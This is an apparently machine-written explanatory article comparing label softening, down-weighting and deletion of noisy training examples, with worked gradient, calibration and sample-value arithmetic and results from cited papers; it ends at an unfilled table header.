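# Softening the labels of noisy training examples instead of removing them

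## What do softening and filtering do to a training example?

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that people or other programs have already labelled. In image classification, an example is a picture labelled with a class; in text classification, it is a passage labelled with a category such as "spam". Large training sets usually contain some examples that are less reliable than the rest. For instance, an annotator may have clicked the wrong button, or a photograph may be too blurred for anyone to tell what it shows. A practitioner who suspects an example can delete it, which is called filtering, or keep it and soften its label, which means replacing the label with a target that spreads some of the probability over the other classes.

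Simple arithmetic shows that softening an example's label, however far, is not equivalent to deleting the example, because the softened example can still affect training.

### Probabilities, loss and gradient

A classifier with K classes computes K numbers for each input, the logits z_1 to z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The class with the largest probability is the model's prediction, and that probability is its confidence. Training compares p with a target distribution q by means of the cross-entropy loss:

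loss = −Σ_k q(k) log p(k)

The usual target is a hard label, which puts probability 1 on the class the annotator chose and 0 on all others. All but one term of the sum are then zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the labelled class. The loss is about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01.

Training lowers the loss using its gradient, which for the logit of class k is p(k) − q(k), a number between −1 and 1. A training step raises the logit when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. With a hard label, the gradient for the labelled class is p − 1. This is always negative because the softmax never quite reaches 1, so the step raises the logit however high it already is. Szegedy and colleagues (2015) warn in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* that the model may overfit, and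 that the growing gap between the top logit and the others makes the model slow to adapt.

A model trained on hard labels can still learn to be uncertain. If a hundred near-identical pictures carry 80 "dog" labels and 20 "cat" labels, the total loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat. But this requires the model to treat the pictures alike, and a large network can fit each one separately. Deep networks easily memorise wrong labels, as *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes, and they then generalise worse even though their training error falls to zero.

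### The softened label

For example i, the softened label is

q_i = (1 − α_i) y_i + α_i r

where y_i is the given hard label, α_i is the softening amount, between 0 and 1, and r is some other distribution over the classes. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, gives this general form with one α for all examples; the index i lets the amount differ from one example to the next. The usual r is uniform, 1/K for every class.

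In *To Smooth or Not?*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022) apply the formula to the classes dog, cat and deer. The hard label for a dog is (1, 0, 0). With α = 0.3 and a uniform r, the dog entry becomes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8, and each of the others becomes 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. The labelled class ends up with 0.8 rather than 0.7 because the uniform r gives it back a third of the 0.3 that was removed.

The cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so the loss on this example now reaches its minimum at a finite gap, where the dog logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. More generally, *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) explains that softening encourages a constant gap between the correct logit and the rest, whose size depends on α, whereas hard labels typically drive the correct logit far above the others.

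The effect of softening depends on r, which can hold the overall class frequencies, the votes of several annotators, or the probabilities that a model predicts for the input. In the last case, softening becomes label correction. At α_i = 1, r completely replaces the given label. If r is uniform, the example then trains the model to give every class the same probability, which is quite different from removing the example.

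Label smoothing is the special case with one α for the whole training set and a uniform r. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with α = 0.1, and reported error rates about 0.2 percentage points lower. They wanted to reduce overconfidence and did not mention doubtful labels in their argument. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation soon adopted it. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the remedies for unreliable labels, although Wei and colleagues found that its advantage disappears when wrong labels are very common.

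### Four treatments of one doubtful example

A training example can be kept, deleted, softened or down-weighted. Down-weighting keeps the hard label and multiplies the example's loss by a number w below 1. In all four cases, the gradient on a logit is w(p − q), where w is the weight, p is the prediction and q is the target.

Take a model with three classes that already gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9.

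| Treatment | Weight | Target for the labelled class | Gradient on its logit | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hard label | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | raises it |
| Delete | 0 | none | 0 | none |
| Down-weight | 0.2 | 1 | −0.02 | raises it slightly |
| Soften (α = 0.6, uniform r) | 1 | 0.6 | +0.3 | lowers it |

Softening reverses the direction of the example's push, so that it lowers the prediction towards 0.6. Deletion removes the push entirely, though other examples still move the prediction because they share the same network weights. The word "softening" is a little misleading here, because the softened label pushes three times as hard as the hard label. When the model is confident, a softened example has more influence than an untouched one.

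The effect is different earlier in training, when the model might give the labelled class a probability of only 0.3. The gradient is then −0.7 with the hard label, −0.14 with the down-weighted one and −0.3 with the softened one. The softened example therefore still pushes the prediction towards its label, less than half as strongly as the hard label would, until the prediction reaches 0.6. The gap between the hard and softened gradients is 0.4 in both cases. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) derive this gap in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, call it the suppression gradient, and point out that it depends only on the target. For a hard label softened towards the uniform distribution, it equals α(1 − 1/K).

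Down-weighting changes how fast an example moves the model toward its label, while softening changes the label itself. Deletion is down-weighting with w = 0, and *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* classifies it that way. No w between 0 and 1 can reproduce the +0.3 in the table, because w only shrinks the −0.1.

Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the loss on a softened label is (1 − α) times the loss on the hard label plus α times the loss on r, as Szegedy and colleagues showed for label smoothing. Softening therefore down-weights the hard-label loss and adds a pull towards r. In the example above, the two terms contribute −0.04 and +0.34.

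Some methods add the second part on purpose. *CMW-Net* (2022) learns a weight v for each example. The paper notes that small or zero weights largely neglect the suspect examples, so the method gives weight v to the loss on the given label and weight 1 − v to the loss on the model's own predicted label. By the same identity, this is softening with α_i = 1 − v. *AutoDO* (2021) keeps weighting and softening separate and learns both a loss multiplier and a soft label for every training example.

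So far the label could have been correct. *Generalized Data Weighting via Class-level Gradient Manipulation* (2021) considers a picture of a cat mislabeled "dog", with "bird" as the third class. The hard label gives the wrong targets for cat and dog but the right target for bird, and down-weighting the example shrinks the training signal for all three together. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to cat despite the label, 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to bird, the gradients on the three logits are as follows.

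| Treatment | Dog (given label) | Cat (true class) | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hard label | −0.8 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Down-weight (w = 0.2) | −0.16 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Soften (α = 0.6, uniform r) | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

Uniform softening halves the false push towards "dog", but it leaves most of the push against "cat" in place and turns the correct push against "bird" into a wrong push towards it. Deleting this example does no harm. Either deletion or an r weighted towards "cat" would have been better for the model here.

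### Three faults under one name

Which treatment suits an example depends, then, on what is wrong with it, and the word "noisy" covers at least three different faults.

The first is a wrong label on a clear input, like the cat above. A competent person who looked again would correct it at once, and the right target is another hard label. Experimenters often imitate this fault by flipping a fixed share of labels at random.

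In the second fault, the label is right but the input has lost the evidence for it. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) produces such cases deliberately. It lowers the contrast of a dog photograph until the fur, snout and ears disappear and the silhouette could be a black cat's. It also adds speckled pixel noise to a handwritten 5, closing the gaps until the digit looks like an 8. "Dog" is still the correct label for the photograph, because someone knew what it showed before it was damaged. But a hard label on the damaged version trains the model to be certain from a silhouette alone. This fault can also lead to the first, because an annotator who sees only the silhouette may well write "cat".

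The third fault, disagreement between competent people about the same clear input, is hardly a fault, because the task leaves room for more than one reading. Whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive depends on how harsh a remark must be before the reader counts it as offensive. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate such differences of interpretation from simple mistakes and items that are hard for everyone, and object that machine learning research commonly treats all disagreement as noise. For these inputs, a natural target is the distribution of the annotators' votes. If six out of ten annotators say "offensive", the target is 0.6 for "offensive" and 0.4 for "not offensive".

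Telling mistakes from honest disagreement takes extra work. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each choice in writing. Two months later they judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error by the annotator's own standard if the annotator later rejected it. When they instead measured errors against the consensus label, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on the rest. Part of this difference comes from the method, since they identified the ambiguous items from the same annotations, but the result still suggests that doubtful labels cluster on particular inputs.

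Honest disagreement may well be the most common of these problems in the data used to train language models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between answers to a prompt. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely due to error. A filter that removed every disputed example would mostly remove legitimate differences of opinion.

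### Calibration

Softening affects a model's confidence, so measuring its effect requires calibration as well as accuracy. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that makes ten predictions with confidence 0.7 is calibrated at that level if seven are correct and overconfident if only four are.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, adopted as their main measure. It sorts predictions into M bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

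ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works an example with nine predictions and bins of width 0.2:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

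The weighted average of the gaps is about 0.104. For comparison, Müller and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured an ECE of 0.150 when it was trained with hard labels and 0.024 when it was trained with label smoothing at α = 0.05.

A low ECE doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful. Pavlovic points out that if seven pictures in ten show cats, a model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time has an ECE of zero, though it has learned nothing about the pictures. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide the failure that matters with degraded inputs. If a model makes ten predictions at confidence 0.7, five on sharp photographs and five on blurred ones, and gets all the sharp ones and two of the blurred ones right, its ECE is again zero because seven out of ten are correct. Yet the model is much too cautious on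 the sharp photographs and much too confident on the blurred ones.

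## What is lost by removing a doubtful example, and what by keeping it?

Removing a doubtful example makes sense if it would teach the model something false or very little. The argument for keeping it is that many of the examples that filters flag have correct labels, and these tend to be the hard and rare ones.

### Memorising wrong labels

Wrong labels often do their harm late in training, when the network fits them and loses accuracy it had already gained. In *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, Albert, Ortego and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-100 by giving some images the label of another class and adding ImageNet images under CIFAR-100 labels. With 20% of each kind, a network with ordinary training reached an accuracy of 63.7% at its best epoch (one pass through the training set) but only 55.5% at its last. In a mixture with 80% faulty examples, accuracy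 fell from 46.0% to 26.0%.

A model that reproduces the labels it has seen also reproduces their errors. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, it will be right about 75% of the time, whereas a model that follows the majority among many similar examples can be right every time. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) gives accuracies of 0.75 and 1 for a toy problem with 25% of labels flipped, depending on the training regime.

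Memorisation also requires a model flexible enough to store the exceptions. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on noisy labels, and its accuracy dropped as the noise rose. When they instead trained only a linear classifier on frozen features from a network that had not been trained on these labels, accuracy stayed nearly flat. With features from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, the linear classifier scored 95.7% on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had got 40% of the labels wrong. They did not filter or soften those labels.

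Deleting doubtful examples can help networks trained in full. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) reports results on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels. Training on all of them gave 70.3% accuracy, and training on the 700,000 that passed a filter gave 72.5%. But most of this gain was possible without deleting anything, since drawing the classes equally often during training raised the unfiltered result to 72.2%. When the classes were balanced this way, the filter added only 0.8 points.

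### How much a noisy label is worth

Noisy labels cost something even when a model doesn't memorise them. Suppose there are two classes and each recorded label is wrong with probability ρ, whatever the input. A classifier with true error rate e disagrees with the recorded label in two situations. Either the classifier is wrong and the label right, with probability e(1 − ρ), or the classifier is right and the label wrong, with probability (1 − e)ρ. Together these give

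disagreement rate = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces this result to Angluin and Laird (1988). The best classifier still disagrees with the fewest labels, but by a smaller margin. At a noise rate of ρ = 0.4, a classifier with 5% true error disagrees with 41% of the labels and one with 15% true error disagrees with 43%, so a ten-point difference in true error produces only a two-point difference in disagreement.

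Chance fluctuations in a sample of n examples shrink as 1/√n, so a learner needs 25 times as many examples to detect a gap one fifth as large. In general, n binary labels, each flipped with probability ρ, are about as useful as (1 − 2ρ)²n clean ones.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Clean labels that 2,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,620 |
| 10% | 1,280 |
| 20% | 720 |
| 30% | 320 |
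| 40% | 80 |
| 50% | 0 |

Diochnos proves a formal version for a learner that chooses, from H candidate classifiers, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. It needs at most 2 ln(2H/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2ρ)²] examples to find a classifier with true error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any learning rule, the worst-case excess error after training on n examples is at least of the order of 1/(κ√n), where κ equals 1 − 2ρ for this kind of noise.

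The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and unrelated to the input, that ρ is below one half, and that the learner cannot tell the better labels from the worse. Diochnos's theorem also requires one of the candidates to be perfectly accurate. The result compares guarantees, so the figure of 80 is a guide to scale, not a prediction for a particular network.

Random label errors do less harm when there are more classes, because they scatter over many wrong answers. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the shrink factor for c classes as 1 − cρ/(c − 1). With ten classes and ρ = 0.4, the factor is 0.56. Squaring it shows that 2,000 noisy labels are as useful as about 620 clean ones, compared with 80 when there are two classes.

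The same paper shows that if the error rate varies with the input, an extra term appears that depends on how the noise correlates with the classifier's successes. A classifier that does well exactly where the labels are worst then looks less accurate than it is, and ranking the candidates by their scores on noisy labels may put them in the wrong order. Blurred photographs could easily cause this, since annotators make more mistakes on them.

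The formula gives noisy labels a value above zero whenever ρ is below one half, so any harm comes from counting them as if they were clean. With 1,000 clean labels and 2,000 noisy ones that are 40% wrong, counting every disagreement equally gives the better classifier the expected lead it would have on 1,000 + 0.2 × 2,000 = 1,400 clean examples, but the lead fluctuates as much as it would on 3,000. The whole set is then worth about 1,400²/3,000, or 653 clean labels, so deleting the noisy labels and keeping the 1,000 clean ones is better. Giving each noisy label a weight of 0.2 is slightly better still, making the set worth 1,080 clean labels.

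### What filters delete

In practice, we don't know in advance which labels are wrong, so a filter usually ranks examples by a trust score, often a trained model's confidence in the recorded label, and removes the lowest-ranked ones. Low confidence can mean the label is wrong, but it can also mean the example is difficult or unusual.

In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) used 19 text and tabular datasets with between 3% and 50% of labels wrong. They deleted examples, starting with the least trusted, and counted how many came from minority classes. With ordinary scores, minority examples were deleted faster than examples overall. In a collection of text messages, about 90% of them legitimate, the five least trusted messages were all labeled "spam", and three really were spam. A filter that removed all five would have deleted three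 correctly labeled examples of the class it was supposed to help detect.

Much of this bias came from the score and could be corrected. Models tend to be underconfident on rare classes, so Chibane and colleagues calibrated the scoring model on held-out data before ranking the examples. The filter then removed minority examples at the same rate as the rest, and classifiers trained on the filtered data had a lower test loss. Even a few dozen held-out examples helped somewhat. In the text-message data, the examples flagged after calibration included two spam messages that had been labeled as legitimate. However, the study used minority classes as a stand-in for hard examples, and none of its datasets contained images, so it is only indirect evidence about blurred or occluded pictures.

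When a filter removes one kind of input more than others, the training set no longer matches the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose that 20% of photographs are blurred, both in the original training set and in use, and that a filter removes 90% of the blurred ones and nothing else. Blurred photographs then make up only 2.4% of the training set, so the model has few examples from which to learn what can still be recognised through blur, or how often its guesses about blurred photographs are wrong.

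An image may be useful even if no label in the dataset fits it. Albert and colleagues hand-checked 6,000 images from WebVision, a dataset built from web searches. About 70% had the right label, 5% belonged to another class in the set, and 24% belonged to none of the classes. Correcting labels can't fix that last group, but the researchers kept those images rather than filtering them out, and softened their labels towards the uniform distribution. On the CIFAR-100 mixture with 20% of each kind of error, adding this step raised their method's best accuracy from 68.1% to 70.5%.

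### The ideal soft label

If a doubtful example stays in the training set, there is a target that would remove the bias from its label completely. Write x for the input, ỹ for the recorded label and y for the unknown true class. The ideal soft label gives each class its true probability in view of both the input and the recorded label:

q(k) = P(y = k | x, ỹ)

For a model that predicts p(k | x), the expected loss on these targets is

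E[−Σ_k q(k) log p(k | x)] = E[ E[−log p(y | x) | x, ỹ] ] = E[−log p(y | x)]

The first step holds because the sum over classes is the average loss that the true labels would produce for that input and recorded label. The second step averages over all inputs and recorded labels, which gives the expected loss on clean labels. The equality holds for every model whose prediction depends only on x, so the gradients also match those of clean training on average.

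Bayes' rule shows what the target requires:

P(y = k | x, ỹ) ∝ P(y = k | x) × P(ỹ | y = k, x)

The first factor is what the input shows, which an average error rate doesn't include. The second is the error rate of the labelling. Suppose again that 40% of labels are wrong, in a balanced problem with two classes, dog and cat, and that the recorded label is "cat".

| Probability of dog from the picture alone | Ideal target for dog | Target for dog from the error rate alone |
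|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (a clear dog) | 0.985 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 (probably a dog) | 0.857 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 (an uninformative blur) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The ideal label and the label based on the error rate agree only when the picture gives no information about its class. If an annotator labels a clear picture of a dog as "cat", that mistake hardly affects the ideal label, but the label based on the error rate still gives "cat" the higher probability.

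*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) sets each example's target to the probability of each class, computed from the recorded label, the class frequencies and the labeling worker's estimated error rates, but not from the image. If all workers are wrong 40% of the time, a clear dog gets a target of 0.6 in 60% of cases and 0.4 in the rest, which averages 0.52. A model that fits these targets will still choose "dog", but with confidence 0.52 when it should be nearly certain. The remaining error of 0.48 is 2ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the workers' error rate, and this quantity also appears in the paper's error bound. Training on the hard noisy labels would have given a confidence of 0.6.

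An average error rate is enough for a different kind of correction. van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, describe a corrected loss whose average over noisy labels equals the loss on clean ones. For two classes with equal error rates it is

[(1 − ρ) × loss on the recorded label − ρ × loss on the other label] / (1 − 2ρ)

At ρ = 0.4, the corrected loss is three times the loss on the recorded label minus twice the loss on the other one. This makes the target (3, −2), which is the opposite of softening and is known as negative smoothing. The correction requires no information about the individual picture, but its weights grow without limit as ρ approaches one half. Khetan and colleagues object that this instability limits its use.

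The first factor of the ideal soft label, P(y = k | x), is what the classifier is supposed to learn, so anyone who could compute it would hardly need to train one. Every practical method substitutes something easier to obtain, such as a measurement of blur, the votes of several annotators or the predictions of a partly trained model. A single quality score can at best estimate the probability that the recorded label is right. That is enough with two classes, because the remaining probability belongs to the other class, but with more classes something else must determine how to divide it.

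### When the quality score is wrong

A bad score has different effects under deletion and softening. For example, a filter might flag 80% of the minority labels in a group of similar pictures and, by mistake, 10% of the majority labels. One group it checks has 100 pictures that clearly show dogs, ten of them wrongly labeled "cat". Another has 100 ambiguous pictures, where the correct probability of dog is 0.8 and 20 are legitimately labeled "cat". If the model treats the pictures in a group alike, it learns the average of their targets.

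| Treatment of the flagged examples | Learned probability of dog, clear group | Learned probability of dog, ambiguous group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Keep the hard labels | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Delete | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Soften (α = 0.8, uniform r) | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Deletion works well on the clear group, but on the ambiguous group it removes most of the honest disagreement and leaves the model overconfident. Softening hardly distorts the ambiguous group but doesn't help with the clear one.

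In the clear group, the filter flags nine correct labels. Deleting these examples matters little when 81 similar ones remain, but a great deal if the nine were the only pictures of a rare breed. Softening their labels keeps the pictures but lowers each target from 1 to 0.6 and the average by 3.6 points. More data of the same kind makes up for random deletions but doesn't remove the underconfidence that softening causes, because the new examples get softened too.

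The filter also misses two wrong labels, which account for another two points lost under softening and slightly more under deletion, where they make up a larger share of the remaining examples. The other 4.8 points lost under softening come from the eight wrong labels that the filter caught, because their softened targets still give "cat" a probability of 0.6.

The prediction is "dog" under all these treatments, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. A network that can memorise individual labels could do worse than the table suggests, because it might fit the two missed labels exactly instead of averaging them with their neighbours.

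### More examples or more reliable labels?

A project that is still collecting data can also pay to have a doubtful example labeled again. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) considers a budget of 12,000 annotations, which can cover 12,000 examples labeled once or 4,000 labeled three times and settled by majority vote.

By the (1 − 2ρ)² rule, single labels are better than majority votes for a two-class problem. If annotators are wrong 40% of the time, a vote of three is wrong 35.2% of the time. The 4,000 voted labels are then worth about 350 clean ones, while the 12,000 single labels are worth 480. With an error rate of 20%, the voted labels are worth about 2,500 clean ones and the single labels about 4,300. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) finds that voting also needs slightly more labels in total when each vote is large enough to make the label almost certainly right,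 although the total includes the same factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)² with either method.

Khetan and colleagues prove that one label per example is the best use of a fixed budget when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. One label per image also gave the lowest error in their CIFAR-10 experiment with much worse simulated workers, about a fifth of whom were always right while the rest guessed at random. Their method depends on telling these two groups apart by checking how often each worker agrees with the model. In a two-class problem, such a workforce is wrong 40% of the time on average, so 2,000 of its labels are worth 80 clean ones to a learner that can't distinguish the workers. If the learner can distinguish them, it has 400 clean labels and can discard the rest. When the researchers estimated reliability in the standard way, without using the model, collecting more labels per image helped,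 up to five.

Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found that repeated labels worked better than single labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 20% of labels wrong, five labels per image reached the highest accuracy target, 99.3%, with the fewest labels in total. With 80% wrong, the best fixed number of labels per image was 15. At 20% noise, single labels reached 98% accuracy after about a million labels, as quickly as three labels per image, but took 28 million to reach 99%, compared with 5.5 million for three per image.

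The two results conflict less than they seem to. Khetan and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of new images, but MNIST has only 60,000 for training, so a budget of millions of labels soon used them up. Bertram and colleagues also took no other measures against noise. At 80% noise, their network learned nothing from single labels, yet Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST that performed well until about 90% of the labels were wrong. The training settings may explain part of the difference. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that the best learning rate falls as noise rises, but Bertram and colleagues used the same base rate at every noise level.

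Whether to keep doubtful labels also depends on what they are for. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) cites Dorner and Hardt's argument that more noisy labels are preferable to fewer cleaned ones for deciding which of two finished classifiers is better. For training, the paper itself finds limits to what a learner can achieve with labels that nobody has cleaned or combined.

When clean and noisy labels are both for sale, a buyer can choose between them by price. Van Rooyen and Williamson's bounds imply that the buyer should choose the data with the lowest price divided by (1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the probability that a label is wrong. A label that is wrong 40% of the time is then worth buying only if it costs less than one twenty-fifth as much as a clean one. Labels already in the training set cost nothing, so only the harm they do can justify deleting them.

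## Does softening every label by the same amount help against wrong labels?

Label smoothing doesn't require knowing which examples are doubtful. But it seems an odd remedy for wrong labels, because it shifts the targets in the same direction as the errors do.

Suppose a group of similar pictures all show dogs, the only other class is cat, and 30% of the labels are wrong. The average hard target for "dog" is then 0.7. With K classes, flipping a share ρ of the labels to random other classes has the same effect on the average target as smoothing the correct labels with α = Kρ/(K − 1). Here α is 0.6, which turns each hard label into 0.7 for the recorded class and 0.3 for the other. Smoothing the noisy labels by this amount lowers the average target for "dog" from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

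The corrected loss that van Rooyen and Williamson describe has the opposite effect. At ρ = 0.3, its targets are 1.75 for the recorded class and −0.75 for the other, so the average target for "dog" is 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1. Experiments have often found smoothing helpful and the correction disappointing, even though, judging by average targets, smoothing should do harm and the correction should be ideal.

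### Smoothing and correction as matrices

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, describe these methods in one framework. For each input, they list the losses that the model would incur under every possible label and multiply the list by a matrix M. The row of M for the recorded label then serves as the target. Hard labels correspond to the identity matrix I, and smoothing corresponds to

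M = (1 − α) I + (α/K) J

where J is a matrix of ones. The errors form a matrix too, usually called T, whose entry T_ij is the probability that an annotator records class j when the true class is i. For random flips, T has the same form as the smoothing matrix, with α = Kρ/(K − 1). Backward correction sets M to the inverse of T, so it is literally smoothing in reverse. This is van Rooyen and Williamson's corrected loss, and a loss for training language models on unreliable preference pairs uses the same correction.

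Forward correction applies T to the model's predictions instead of its losses. If the model gives "dog" a probability of p and 30% of labels are flipped, the corrected probability that the recorded label is "dog" is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), and the loss compares this number with the recorded label. When p is 1, the corrected probability is 70%, which matches the data. The loss on a wrong label is at most −log 0.3, or about 1.2, whereas the ordinary loss has no upper limit.

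When labels are flipped at random, none of these methods changes which class has the highest average target. In the example, "dog" stays ahead at 0.58, 0.7 or 1. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, models trained with any of these methods would predict the same classes and differ only in confidence. Any difference in accuracy must come from how training works on a limited number of examples.

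### Results with 20% wrong labels

Lukasik and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels at random and tested on clean labels. The CIFAR results below all use a ResNet-32, a small image network, and α = 0.1. For ImageNet, the table gives each method's result at its best α, which was 0.2 for smoothing and 0.4 for forward correction.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
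|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 70.86% | 80.44% | 57.06% |
| Label smoothing | 71.55% | 83.95% | 60.70% |
| Forward correction | 73.35% | 80.78% | 61.29% |
| Backward correction | – | 77.23% | 53.91% |

Smoothing beat hard labels on all three datasets, though by only 0.7 points on ImageNet, where α = 0.6 already did slightly worse than no smoothing. Backward correction, which has the right average target when α matches the noise, did worse than hard labels at this small α and overtook them only at much larger values. On the CIFAR datasets, all three methods improved when α was well above the true noise rate, so the best α can't be set from the share of wrong labels alone.

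The researchers also checked the CIFAR-100 network's predictions on its own training pictures. It reproduced 17.88% of the wrong labels when trained with hard labels, but only 8.32% with α = 0.2. Softening also raised the share of mislabeled pictures it assigned to their true class from 39.92% to 53.01%. This gain is larger than the drop in reproduced wrong labels, so some of the pictures it now got right must previously have been assigned to a third class. Accuracy on the correctly labeled training pictures rose from 86.75% to 88.27%.

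Calibration improved only slightly at α = 0.1 and got worse at α = 0.2, with the ECE going from 0.111 with hard labels to 0.108 and 0.156. Müller and colleagues had seen a large improvement on clean CIFAR-100 labels, but here the wrong labels had already lowered the average target, which may be why smoothing helped so little. Forward and backward correction did even worse at α = 0.2, with ECEs of 0.165 and 0.266. They made the network more confident in the true label but also in the wrong one.

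Later experiments support a modest amount of smoothing. *Memorization-Dilation* (2022) reports that smoothing consistently beat hard labels under label noise. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026), which tested smoothing alongside filtering on a text task, found that α = 0.1 worked best and that predictions got worse at 0.15 and above.

### Why extra noise can reduce memorisation

Lukasik and colleagues attribute the benefit to regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Smoothing adds a term to the hard-label loss that pulls predictions towards the uniform distribution. This term is the same whatever label the annotator recorded, so it contains no information about which labels are wrong. In a linear classifier, the term alone would shrink all the weights to zero, and a model with small weights has more trouble fitting isolated exceptions.

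For a linear model trained with squared error on centred inputs, smoothing multiplies every weight by exactly 1 − α. All the class scores shrink together, so the predictions don't change, and this shrinkage can't explain a gain in accuracy. With cross-entropy, the boundary between classes can move. In a test with two clusters of points, the researchers mislabeled 5% of one class, and the boundary shifted towards that class. Smoothing moved it back, and so did an ordinary penalty on large weights. They did not prove that this happens in deep networks.

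A wrong label in a dataset is the same every time the network sees the example, so the network can memorise it. Smoothing resembles the average of random label flips that are redrawn at every training step, which the network can't memorise because they keep changing. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses training with such flips. At first the network learns both the general pattern and the irrelevant details of individual inputs. Later the flips stop it from memorising more of the details, while it continues to learn the pattern. Smoothing uses only the average of the flips, without their randomness, so this result supports smoothing only indirectly.

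Kudo reaches a related conclusion using the information bottleneck, a theory of how to discard information about an input while keeping the information relevant to its label. If the model is flexible and no input occurs with two different labels, smoothing can reach the best possible trade-offs between these two aims. In Kudo's experiments, smoothed models were also less sensitive to features unrelated to the label. But smoothing was not always optimal when the same input had conflicting labels, and label noise can give near-identical pictures conflicting labels.

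### Negative labels

Lukasik and colleagues used a single noise rate. Wei and colleagues varied it and also let α go below zero. Let α* be the amount of smoothing that works best on clean labels. With two classes, random flips leave a fraction 1 − 2ρ of the difference between the average targets, and smoothing leaves 1 − α of what remains. To end up with the same targets as on clean labels, we need (1 − α)(1 − 2ρ) = 1 − α*, which gives

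α = (α* − 2ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

Suppose α* = 0.1. If 3% of labels are wrong, α should be about 0.04, because the errors already provide more than half of the smoothing. At 5% they provide all of it, so hard labels are best. At 20% they provide too much, and the formula gives α = −0.5, which makes the target 1.25 for the recorded class and −0.25 for the other. If α* = 0, the formula is the same as backward correction.

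When a label has a negative entry for a class, lowering that class's probability reduces the loss more than it would with a hard label. On a single example, the loss keeps falling without limit as the model grows more certain, so there is no best prediction. Only conflicting labels on similar examples can stop this. If 80% of the dog pictures have the target (1.25, −0.25) and the other 20% have the reverse, the average target for "dog" is 0.95, the same as smoothing clean labels with α = 0.1.

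Wei and colleagues tested an α of −1.5 at two noise levels on Waveform, a small dataset with two classes. Hard clean labels gave a loss of 0.18. With 30% of labels flipped, the noise level for which the formula gives this α, the loss was similar, at 0.19. With only 10% flipped, the α no longer matched the noise, and the loss fell to about −62,000.

The clearest support for the formula comes from AGNews, a set of news articles in four classes. For K classes, the formula becomes α = [(K − 1)α* − Kρ] / [(K − 1) − Kρ], and α* was 0 for AGNews.

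| Wrong labels | α from the formula | Accuracy at α = 0.2 | Accuracy with hard labels | Accuracy at the formula's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
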